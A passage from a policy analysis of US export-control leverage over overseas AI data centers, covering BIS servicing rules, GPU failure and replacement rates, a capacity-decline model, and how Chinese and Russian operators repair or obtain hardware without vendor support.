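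Section 744.24 adds to servicing leverage in two ways. First, it covers software and technology associated with the chips, so a nonpublic update for a data center over the threshold needs an export license. Spare GPUs need one too, and RPL probably wouldn't remove that requirement, because restrictions on end use normally override license exceptions unless the restriction's own text provides otherwise. Second, the section applies after delivery, because the EAR treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a "transfer," which can also need an export license. G42 no longer needs an export license to buy GPUs, but if it received them for Emirati customers and later rented 200 or more to a Chinese company, it would need one for that change. Renting them without a license would be a violation, and General Prohibition Ten would then apply to anyone who serviced those GPUs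 knowing of the violation.

The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding sites together as issues for industry to raise. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The BIS staff who have to interpret § 744.24 may therefore not know exactly what its drafters intended.

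### The 90-day demand

For data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold, the 90 days to obtain an export license end on February 17, 2027.

The "future export restrictions" that they otherwise face could cover more than new chips. Spare GPUs, nonpublic firmware files and software license keys are also future exports, so the phrase is broad enough to include a partial cut-off. The rule partly causes a cut-off anyway, because suppliers that know how the data center operates would need an export license under § 744.24 for each of those items. The phrase doesn't cover public drivers or ordinary advice, and it isn't an order to switch anything off.

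Elsewhere in the rule, BIS more specifically threatens foreign persons involved in evasion with placement on the Entity List and "temporary export prohibitions." Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new export license requirements.

Whether BIS can go further against these data centers depends on whether earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely were lawful. Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. The 2009 and 2014 opinions are an obvious reason to doubt those assertions, because an operator could say that it relied on BIS's published view. If the earlier deployments were lawful, General Prohibition Ten doesn't apply to those chips, at least until the 90 days run out, and Nvidia can keep servicing them. If they were violations, every firm that knowingly repairs the machines is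 already exposed to liability, so a cautious vendor might stop servicing them before anyone settles the question.

### Chips bought through overseas affiliates

There is similar uncertainty about chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries abroad. In late spring 2026, BIS published guidance that exporters need a license to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. The guidance named Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350x, according to Hoodline's *Feds Move To Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. An industry source told Reuters that the loophole might have let through "hundreds of thousands" of chips, though nobody seems to have a firm count.

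The guidance created extra compliance work for companies that maintain existing servers, since they now have to ask who ultimately owns their customers, but it didn't order any data center to shut those servers down. The principle wasn't new. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) had already restricted the license exceptions available for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies "wherever located." When the guidance came out, BIS hadn't settled whether to pursue past sales. If it decided that those sales were violations, General Prohibition Ten would bar knowing repairs to a very large number of GPUs, and RPL would be no defense because the chips hadn't been exported lawfully.

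### The Entity List and denial orders

BIS can also restrict specific recipients through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that exporters can't supply without an export license. BIS and the other agencies involved can add a company for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, without proving a violation. A listing usually covers everything subject to the EAR, including the fans and power supplies that otherwise need no export license, and usually rules out license exceptions. When the US government listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, BIS had to issue a temporary general license so that suppliers could keep maintaining existing networks and updating existing phones. A listing can evidently interrupt servicing, but it doesn't cover published software or advice that contains no controlled information.

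A temporary denial order goes further. Under *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*, BIS can issue one when it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. These orders usually last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them, as it has done against Russian airlines. Their standard terms forbid others to service US-controlled items that the denied party owns, and define servicing to include installation, maintenance, repair, modification and testing. That makes a denial order the best legal fit for a full cut-off. The difficulty is showing that a violation is imminent, which would be fairly easy if a recipient were still renting GPUs to a forbidden customer but much harder if it had only filed a report late.

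The table shows which legal step would stop each kind of servicing. "Updates" means nonpublic updates, because none of these steps reliably stops a recipient from using a public download.

| Recipient | Replacement GPUs | Updates | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed buyer, no proven breach | BIS suspends RPL, or lists the buyer | BIS suspends TSU, or lists the buyer | Denial order if a violation is imminent; otherwise Nvidia's own choice |
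| Licensed buyer that broke a condition | RPL ends automatically; General Prohibition Ten applies | General Prohibition Ten, or a denial order | General Prohibition Ten, or a denial order |
| Holder of smuggled chips | Already unlawful for suppliers that know | Already unlawful for suppliers that know | Already unlawful for suppliers that know |
| Overseas cloud company above the threshold | § 744.24 | § 744.24 | General Prohibition Ten if there was a violation; otherwise a denial order |

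For G42, "suspends RPL" would also have to mean withdrawing the company's special approval, because that approval allows spare GPUs to be sent to it without a license exception.

All these steps formally apply to foreign suppliers too, because the EAR cover the item regardless of the nationality of the person handling it. An integrator in Abu Dhabi that repaired a denied party's GPUs could lose its own access to American goods. That risk would worry a company that also works for Microsoft or Oracle much more than a small repair shop in Shenzhen that already buys its parts on the gray market.

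## Estimate how fast a cut-off cluster would lose capacity

Even if every supplier obeyed a cut-off, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a normal stock of spares would probably still have at least 90,000 working three years later. This estimate is quite uncertain, and on pessimistic assumptions fewer than 40,000 would still work. Most of the uncertainty comes from two numbers that operators seldom publish: the share of faults that permanently disable a GPU, and the share of disabled GPUs that the owner can get repaired.

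### Interruptions are not permanent failures

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), unexpected problems interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days. Meta put 148 of these down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The job used 16,384 Nvidia H100s, so the annualized failure rate (the share of units that would fail in a year at the observed rate) works out as:

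(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

(Meta's table gives the 148 GPU faults as 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts in the table do add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the error.)

In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov published the 9% figure and tripled it to get 27% over three years. Even if every fault destroyed a GPU, the three-year loss would be only about 24%, because each year's failures come out of a smaller group.

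The bigger problem is that Meta counted interruptions to a job. A GPU that crashed twice and worked again after each restart would count twice, and Meta didn't report how many GPUs it replaced. Its staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but this doesn't show that little hardware broke, because software handled the other interruptions automatically, and software can swap a broken server for a healthy one as easily as it can restart a working one.

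The two measures can differ greatly, as they did on a later Meta job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, or 0.84 per server per year. If each had been a permanent failure, Meta would have lost more than half the job's servers within a year, yet the job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. A few bad servers can also cause many interruptions. Meta traced 37 of them, all involving corrupted numbers, to seven servers.

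Some operators separate faults by what it took to clear them. According to figures cited in *Leto* (2026), a restart on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures weren't all permanent, because they include GPUs that needed only a hardware reset. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 89 automatic recoveries out of 99 recorded failures, but it counts moving work to healthy servers as recovery, so some of the faulty machines may have stayed broken.

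### How many GPUs operators replace

Replacement records are a better guide, and the best recent ones come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 895 days of operation for Delta's 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) and 146 days for its 608 H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, but Delta's staff replaced only four of those chips. They also replaced two H100s.

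- A100: 4 ÷ 448 × 365 ÷ 895 ≈ 0.4% a year
- H100: 2 ÷ 608 × 365 ÷ 146 ≈ 0.8% a year

These counts are so small that the true rate could be as high as about 0.9% for the A100s and 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, and a commercial cluster would probably use its GPUs more. Still, even 3% is a third of the figure people usually quote.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2017, without vendor support. The operators cleared 50 of 58 incidents by restarting software or rebooting servers. The other eight required replacement parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. That is again a GPU failure rate of about 0.8%, but one failure is too few to give a reliable rate, and second-hand GPUs have already survived the early months in which defective units tend to fail.

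The largest long-term record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to the reliability of a GB300, but no newer study covers as much time. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. *SSH-Net* (2026) used a cleaned version of the same data, covering 19,319 GPUs. The first serious fault was a lost connection to the server for 1,127 of them and a memory error for 3,093. Both kinds of fault can lead to replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Together they affected roughly 4% of the GPUs a year, which is probably somewhat above the true rate of permanent failure.

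Titan's operators also had to rework its GPUs three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. A defect like that can affect thousands of units at once. An owner without the manufacturer's help would find it much harder to fix than scattered ordinary failures, and an average annual failure rate doesn't capture that risk.

### IBM's servers and the vendor's repairs

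*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month because of hardware, and 5% in the worst case. These rates look far worse than failure rates for individual GPUs, but the two aren't comparable because each server has eight A100s. At 2% a month, 100 servers would have about 24 crashes in a year, though some servers might crash more than once.

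The main cause of crashes was the baseboard, the circuit board that holds all eight GPUs. The second was NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs, along with the switches that route its traffic. In both cases IBM had to take the server out of the cluster, and the vendor did most of the repairs. Ordinary memory modules also caused some crashes, but IBM's own staff could replace those. IBM doesn't give the share of crashes that needed the vendor, but its account implies that most did.

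IBM's figures therefore measure something close to dependence on servicing. When a baseboard fails, its eight GPUs may still work, but after a cut-off they would sit idle until someone found another board for them. The 2% also excludes faults that didn't crash the host, including failures of individual GPUs.

Repairs can be slow even for a customer in good standing. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators where the outside vendor's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly broken servers returned to use.

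### Blackwell racks

Nobody seems to have published a replacement rate for the GB200 or GB300 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which G42 and Humain are buying. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists among its topics the GB200's unreliability and downtime from its backplane, which connects the trays in a rack. That was early in the product's life, and new machines often become more reliable.

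On the *SIGMA* cluster, for example, the longest time a large job ran before a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the failure rate of Meta's training jobs on AMD's MI350X also more than halved from its peak as Meta's engineers dealt with memory faults and silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong answers without reporting an error.

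A recipient cut off in its cluster's first six months of operation would have the most faults and miss many of the fixes, while one cut off two years later would start with a much more stable machine. This is a reason to expect more leverage over a new cluster, provided that the recipient already depends on it.

How fast a cluster loses capacity also depends on the design of its racks. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 rack as having 18 trays of GPUs and nine trays of NVLink switches. Each switch tray holds two switch chips, and each of the 72 GPUs connects to every switch chip. A broken switch tray therefore affects the whole rack, but each GPU loses only two of its 18 connections, so the rack may be able to keep working more slowly.

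It is unclear how often this would happen. *Beam Model Technical Report* traces most of its NVLink faults to the switches, so switches do fail in practice. But Cui and colleagues recorded 1,922 NVLink errors on Delta's A100s and none on its H100s.

### The claim that GPUs last three years at most

A cut-off would be a severe threat if the most alarming claim about GPU lifetimes were true. According to that claim, which Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware, a GPU lasts one to two years, and three at most, at the 60–70% utilization typical of AI data centers. The claim came from a social media post in which a pseudonymous investor quoted an unnamed person described as a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov wrote that he couldn't verify who the person was, but found the claim plausible because these GPUs consume 700 watts or more.

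According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the quotation probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. That gives the insiders a reason to sound confident, and this one offered a rough opinion instead of failure data. Goedecke also cites evidence that chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips of its own design running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server.

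The companies' statements aren't strong evidence by themselves. Both companies benefit if investors think their hardware lasts, and we can't tell from some surviving eight-year-old chips how many others failed. Delta's records are stronger evidence. An average life of two years implies a failure rate of about 50% a year, at which Delta would have lost roughly 300 of its 448 A100s. Even if lighter use had halved that rate, Delta would have lost about 200, but its staff replaced four.

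The claim makes more sense as a statement about economics. Owners often retire working GPUs because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Goedecke points out that Titan was shut down for this kind of reason, because its operators wanted to put the money and maintenance effort into its successor. A recipient that can't buy successors has no such reason to retire its old GPUs, so after a cut-off the relevant lifetime is how long they physically last.

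### A model of the decline

A simple model shows what these rates imply for a cut-off cluster. Suppose a cluster starts with N₀ GPUs in use and S spares, and that a fraction λ (lambda) of the GPUs in use fail permanently each year. While there are spares, the owner replaces each failed GPU and capacity stays level. About λN₀ GPUs fail per year, so the spares last for:

t* = S ÷ (λN₀)

After that, the number of working GPUs shrinks in proportion to how many are left:

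N(t) = N₀e^(−λ(t − t*))

Substituting t* into the second formula gives a more convenient version:

N(t) = N₀e^(−(λt − S/N₀))

In this form of the estimate, a 5% stock of spares offsets only the first 5 percentage points of accumulated failures, whether those take seven weeks or six years to occur.

Our example cluster has 100,000 GPUs and 5,000 spares. A 5% stock is fairly ordinary. Cui and colleagues recommend 5% extra capacity, IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare servers for 60 in use because hardware problems occurred almost every week. The table shows how much of the cluster would still be working at different failure rates.

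| Permanent failures per year | Where the rate comes from | Spares last | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Delta's H100 replacements | 6 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | Titan's serious faults, if all were permanent | 15 months | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| 9% | Llama 3's GPU and memory interruptions, if all were permanent | 7 months | 96% | 80% | 67% |
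| 24% | IBM's average of 2% of hosts a month, with no repairs | 11 weeks | 83% | 51% | 32% |
| 36% | 3% of hosts a month, within IBM's range, with no repairs | 7 weeks | 73% | 36% | 17% |

The last three rows treat every fault as permanent, which is wrong for Llama 3 and too pessimistic for IBM. To correct for this, split the rate into three parts:

λ = f × p × (1 − r)

Here f is the number of faults per GPU per year, p is the share of faults that are permanent, and r is the share of permanently failed units that the owner gets repaired. (This assumes that repairs are quick and that a repaired unit is as good as any other.)

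At Llama 3's fault rate of 9% a year, if only one fault in ten is permanent, λ falls to 0.9% and the spares last more than five years. If all the faults are permanent but the owner gets half the failed units repaired, or if half are permanent and none are repaired, λ is 4.5% and capacity after three years is 92% instead of 80%.

Repairs matter even more in the worst case, a failure rate of 36% a year. Repairing half the failed units raises capacity after three years from 36% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 94%. A recipient with access to competent repair shops could avoid most of the loss, even with hardware as fault-prone as IBM's. Extra spares help less. At a 9% failure rate, doubling the stock to 10% of the cluster raises capacity after three years only from 80% to 84%.

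For a cluster of H100-type servers, a λ of 2–5% seems the most reasonable guess. It should be higher than at Delta, because a commercial operator would use the GPUs more heavily and some broken boards would stay broken. It should be well below IBM's rate of host crashes, because the owner could reuse the good GPUs from a broken server. In this range, the cluster would have 90–99% of its capacity left after three years. Blackwell racks could do noticeably worse, but it is hard to say how much worse without public data.

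The US approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. At a loss rate of 4% a year, a recipient with that many chips would lose about 1,400 GPUs annually, and 1,750 spares would cover its losses for the first 15 months.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a constant failure rate, but hardware usually fails more often as it ages. Goedecke reads the Titan data as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled positions survived three years. After six years, survival in that part of the machine ranged from over 90% to just over 60%, depending on the exact position. If a cut-off cluster's failure rate rose steadily from 4% to 8% over three years, it would finish with 88% of its capacity instead of 93%.

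Memory may be one source of this aging. Nvidia's recent GPUs have spare rows of memory that can replace faulty ones, but a GPU can run out of spares. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often on Delta's H100s as on its A100s. Row replacement also failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s, even though they observed the H100s for much less time.

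Failures of shared parts could speed up the decline. If, in addition to a 4% failure rate for GPUs, 3% of racks a year lost a part that the whole rack needed and the owner couldn't replace, a cluster of about 1,400 racks would have around 42 sitting idle after the first year. Capacity after three years would be 85% instead of 93%. The 3% is illustrative, since nobody has published the real figure. Ordinary network links are probably a smaller problem. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, cites a failure rate at Alibaba of 0.057% a month, or about 0.7% a year, for the links between servers and their nearest switch.

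Cannibalization, or stripping some machines to repair others, helps the owner keep more racks running. If nine GB300 racks each lose one of their nine switch trays, the owner can use the eight good trays from one rack to repair the other eight, so it loses one rack instead of nine. The stripped rack also supplies up to 72 GPUs as spares. This works only if the parts are interchangeable and their firmware versions match, but an owner with more than a thousand nearly identical racks should usually find a match.

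The largest omission is probably the difference between training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). In most large training jobs, all the GPUs have to finish each step together, so one failure stops everything until the job restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs at Meta, which has a large engineering staff and full vendor support, would have a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover. If each recovery took the full 10 minutes, the job would spend only 44% of its time training.

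A job running so close to its limit is very sensitive to extra faults. If missing fixes and worn parts raised the failure rate by half, there would be a failure every 12 minutes and only two minutes of training between recoveries. A cluster could be almost useless for the largest jobs even with nearly all its GPUs working. Finding the cause of a problem can also take longer without the vendor's engineers. A faulty power component in one of 96 servers once slowed an IBM job on 768 GPUs almost threefold.

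A recipient could work around this by running smaller jobs, since Meta lost only 3–5% of its time with 32,000 GPUs. It could also copy the method published by Salpekar and colleagues, which restarts only the group of GPUs containing the fault while the others keep running. They estimate that this raises useful training time on 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%. But building it takes strong engineers, whom a recipient might not have.

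Chip failures disrupt inference much less than training, because separate groups of chips can serve different users. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that recovers from the loss of one AI chip in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. They tested it with DeepSeek V3, a model divided into many "experts," only some of which process each piece of text. Losing one in 32 experts barely reduced the model's accuracy. A recipient that mostly sells inference would therefore lose capacity roughly as the capacity-loss model predicts, while one that trains very large models could lose more capacity, and lose it sooner.

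### Missing new chips costs more than breakdowns

So far these estimates measure physical loss, the fall in the number of working GPUs. A recipient that can't buy new chips also suffers relative loss, as everyone else's computing power grows. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for three years, sales would grow by a factor of:

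2.5³ ≈ 15.6

After three years without new chips, a cluster with no breakdowns would shrink to about 6% of its original size relative to new sales, and one with a 9% failure rate and no repairs would shrink to about 5%. Fairly bad breakdowns would therefore add only about one percentage point to the recipient's loss from missing the new chips.

The gap is also large for a single generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that engineering samples of Nvidia's next rack delivered 5.4 times as much inference per megawatt as the GB200 when running a DeepSeek model. A company with a fixed 200-megawatt power supply could in principle multiply its output several times by upgrading, though the gain over the newer GB300 would be smaller. Losing 10% or even 20% of the old GPUs is minor compared with the gain from upgrading.

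Prices show the same pattern. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that the cost of renting an H100 fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025, although the chips worked as well as before. GPUs also tend to leave the most demanding work before many of them wear out. Epoch AI defines frontier models as the ten largest by training compute at the time. For five chip designs starting with the V100, it found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. By that measure, GB300s would stop being used to train frontier models around 2029. If the US cut off a recipient today, breakdowns would have removed roughly 10% of its GPUs by then.

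Relative loss, however, comes from the denial of new chips, not from the cut-off itself. Denial would harm a recipient that is still buying far more than losing service on the GPUs it already has. The threat of a cut-off would therefore add little to the threat of denial, except during a cluster's first months or for very large training jobs.

Relative loss also matters only to a recipient that needs to keep up with rivals. A government that wants to run surveillance software or a domestic chatbot needs a certain amount of computing power, and it can keep using the same 100,000 GPUs whatever its rivals buy. Physical loss is the relevant measure for that government, and on the central estimate it would still have at least 90,000 working GPUs after three years.

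## Find out how well recipients manage without the vendor

How long a cut-off cluster lasts depends heavily on whether its owner can get broken GPUs repaired without Nvidia. Some owners already have to. Data centers in China run Nvidia chips that the company refuses to service, and Russian firms lost most of their Western computing vendors in 2022. As far as outsiders can tell, both have kept operating, but at a higher cost. There is much less evidence about Blackwell racks than about older servers.

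### Nvidia's claim about smuggled systems

Nvidia maintains that unsupported data centers don't work. In July 2025 a spokesperson called building them from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically," because the company services only authorized products (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'*). Nvidia also told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" (*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Chief executive Jensen Huang told shareholders much the same in June (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026).

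The claim is plausible for the largest training clusters, where faults are frequent and hard to trace. But Nvidia hasn't published any failure or uptime figures, and it benefits if the claim discourages smugglers' customers and persuades Washington that diverted chips do little harm. Its account of smuggling has also changed. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). In October 2026 an Israeli security firm found 32 Blackwell B300 chips in the network of the state-owned carrier China Telecom. Nvidia then called smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

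Prices are some evidence against Nvidia's claim. The Next Web reports that B300 servers sold for about $1 million on China's gray market in June 2026, nearly double the US list price. The premium is due to scarcity, so it doesn't show that support is worthless. But buyers who know Nvidia won't help them probably wouldn't pay that much for servers they expected to sit idle.

### The Shenzhen repair trade

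Owners of banned GPUs in China can turn to independent repair shops. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters in July 2025 that around a dozen companies offered such repairs, mostly for H100s but also for A100s and some other chips (full report in BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*). The repairs are legal in China, though Nvidia can't lawfully do them.

One of the firms had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room for 256 servers where it can imitate a customer's data center. In 2025 the other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, and it says it can handle up to 200 a month. Their work ranges from replacing fans to diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU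 BLACK MARKET* (2025) found shops salvaging components from dead boards, so the supply of parts should grow as more GPUs fail.

The larger firm charges 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per GPU, and the smaller one about 10% of the GPU's original price. A replacement H100 cost $45,000–53,000 on Chinese black-market sites at the time, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. A repair at the larger firm therefore cost 3–6% of the price of a replacement. Even if only half the repairs worked and the firm charged for the failed ones too, each GPU saved would cost at most about $5,600. An authorized customer would usually get a free replacement under Nvidia's warranty, which normally lasts three years, so going without the vendor does add a cost, but a small one compared with the price of the chip.

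A repair shop can't fix every fault, because some require new firmware. Dell's support note *PowerEdge:XE9680* deals with H100s and H200s that disappear from a server while it is running. Dell links the fault to poor signals on the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine, and its remedy is a firmware update, so replacing parts on the GPU might not help. In May 2026, the note still listed the corrected versions for the H800 and H20, two models that Nvidia made for China, as yet to be determined. However, an owner can update every server of that type with one copy of the firmware file, while each dead GPU needs its own spare.

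### Could the shops keep up with the failures?

How well recipients manage without the vendor depends on how many smuggled GPUs there are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a Blackwell chip counts as more than one.) The median is only 3% of the world's AI computing power, which fits Nvidia's description of a "drop in the bucket", but it is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

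Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. One method starts from smuggling cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling. That gave a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid middlemen, which gave about 700,000. The final range is so wide mainly because the detection rate is close to guesswork.

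For repairs, the number of physical chips matters more than their computing power. Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. The two Shenzhen firms could together repair up to 700 a month, or 8,400 a year. If the ten or so other companies each matched the smaller firm's 200 a month, the whole trade could handle:

(700 + 10 × 200) × 12 = 32,400 GPUs a year

The table compares these capacities with the failures that 466,000 GPUs would produce.

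| Failures per year | Where the rate comes from | GPUs failing per year | Share two firms could repair | Share twelve firms could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Delta's H100 replacements | 3,700 | All | All |
| 4% | Titan's serious faults | 18,600 | 45% | All |
| 9% | Llama 3's interruptions, if all were permanent | 41,900 | 20% | 77% |
| 20% | One repair every five years | 93,200 | 9% | 35% |
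| 50% | One repair every two years | 233,000 | 4% | 14% |

The last two rows come from people in the Chinese industry, who told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. That range may overstate how often GPUs fail seriously, because people who sell repairs see mainly GPUs that have broken, and they may be counting worn fans and other small jobs. Delta's records point to a much lower rate of serious failures. If the industry estimate were right, most broken GPUs in China would be going unrepaired, unless large owners fix their own.

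If around 4% of GPUs fail each year, which is more likely, the repair trade that Reuters described had roughly enough capacity to handle the failures. The comparison is loose, because the repair firms gave their maximum capacity, nobody has published how often their repairs succeed, and the firms also serve owners of A100s that entered China lawfully before the 2022 ban. But the smuggled fleet was well below 466,000 when Reuters reported, so fewer GPUs would have needed repair, and the shops may have expanded since. A reasonable guess is that a Chinese owner of H100s can get at least half its failed GPUs repaired. In the capacity model, that would make a 5% stock of spares last two and a half years instead of 15 months.

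### Blackwell systems in China

Smugglers have moved on to Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI thinks made up roughly half of the GPUs smuggled in 2025. Six people told The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next major model (*DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the scheme they described. If their account is accurate, a Blackwell cluster can do serious training work without vendor support.

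The details make this less encouraging for a Gulf buyer. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that Nvidia or its partners first installed and tested the machines at data centers in Southeast Asia, and that dealers then took them apart and shipped the pieces to China. The vendor had therefore already done some of the early screening for defective units. Knowing they would get no support, the smugglers also preferred servers with eight GPUs, which are easier to move and maintain than a 72-GPU rack. G42 and Humain, by contrast, are buying GB300 systems on the assumption that support will continue.

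At least one full rack has reached China. In November 2026 the company Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Bloomberg's reporters looked up its serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte then matched it to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The bank presumably expected the rack to keep some value without a warranty. The loan papers don't show how well it runs or who maintains it.

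Independent repair of Blackwell hardware may take a few years to develop outside China. Ekoi, a repair business in Japan, offers in its advertisement *Datacenter GPU Repair* to replace individual memory stacks on H100s and H200s, but it doesn't accept B100s and B200s because Nvidia's warranty still covers them. The advertisement is weak evidence that Ekoi has many customers, but its reason for excluding these chips makes sense, since few owners pay for a repair they can get free. Nvidia began shipping B200s in larger quantities in 2025, so most of their three-year warranties will run until 2028 or later. A Gulf recipient that lost support in 2027 might therefore find few experienced people to hire.

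### Russia after vendors withdrew

Nvidia suspended sales in Russia in March 2022, stopped selling and renewing some software licenses that summer, and in October announced that it was "ceasing all activities" there, according to a timeline by Leave Russia, a project that tracks companies' exits. Two years later it blocked driver downloads. Ukrainska Pravda's *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (2024) reports that users in Russia and Belarus could no longer download new software for GeForce cards, Nvidia's gaming line, but could still get it through a VPN. Russian users therefore had open access to driver downloads for more than two and a half years after sales stopped, and the block that followed was easy to evade.

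According to Alcorn (2023), Russian media reported in January 2023 that Intel and Microsoft had quietly reopened downloads and updates in Russia. Withholding updates from a whole country also affects ordinary users, and a vendor may not want to leave their machines unpatched for years.

The effect was sharper when Nvidia stopped renewing software licenses for Grid, an earlier name for its vGPU line. *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* (Andreikovets), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that without the licenses, a server with two Nvidia cards could host two cloud gamers at once instead of eight. The hardware was intact but had lost three-quarters of its capacity for cloud gaming, and cloud gaming prices in Russia started to rise. This seems to have hurt more, and more quickly, than any other loss of service in the Russian case, but it affected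 only companies that divided up their GPUs.

Carnegie Politika (2023) found that PC parts were still largely available in Russia but that server equipment had become much harder to get. Traders then found routes through other countries, and Russian media later reported that the supply of servers and storage had returned to its pre-sanctions level (Tom's Hardware, *Russian media claims server and storage supply has returned to pre-sanctions levels*). The investigative outlet The Insider cites a figure of 35,000 servers delivered in 2024. It also found that Russian server makers depend on parts from Taiwan, China and South Korea, which arrive through shell companies that it traced to larger buyers.

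Parts from these channels are less reliable. K2Tech, a Russian IT services company, estimates that 18.2% of server and storage parts on the Russian market were counterfeit by the end of 2025, and close to 80% in some segments, according to www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026). K2Tech may gain from making other suppliers look risky, but if its estimate is roughly right, an operator has to test every part it buys and order more than it needs.

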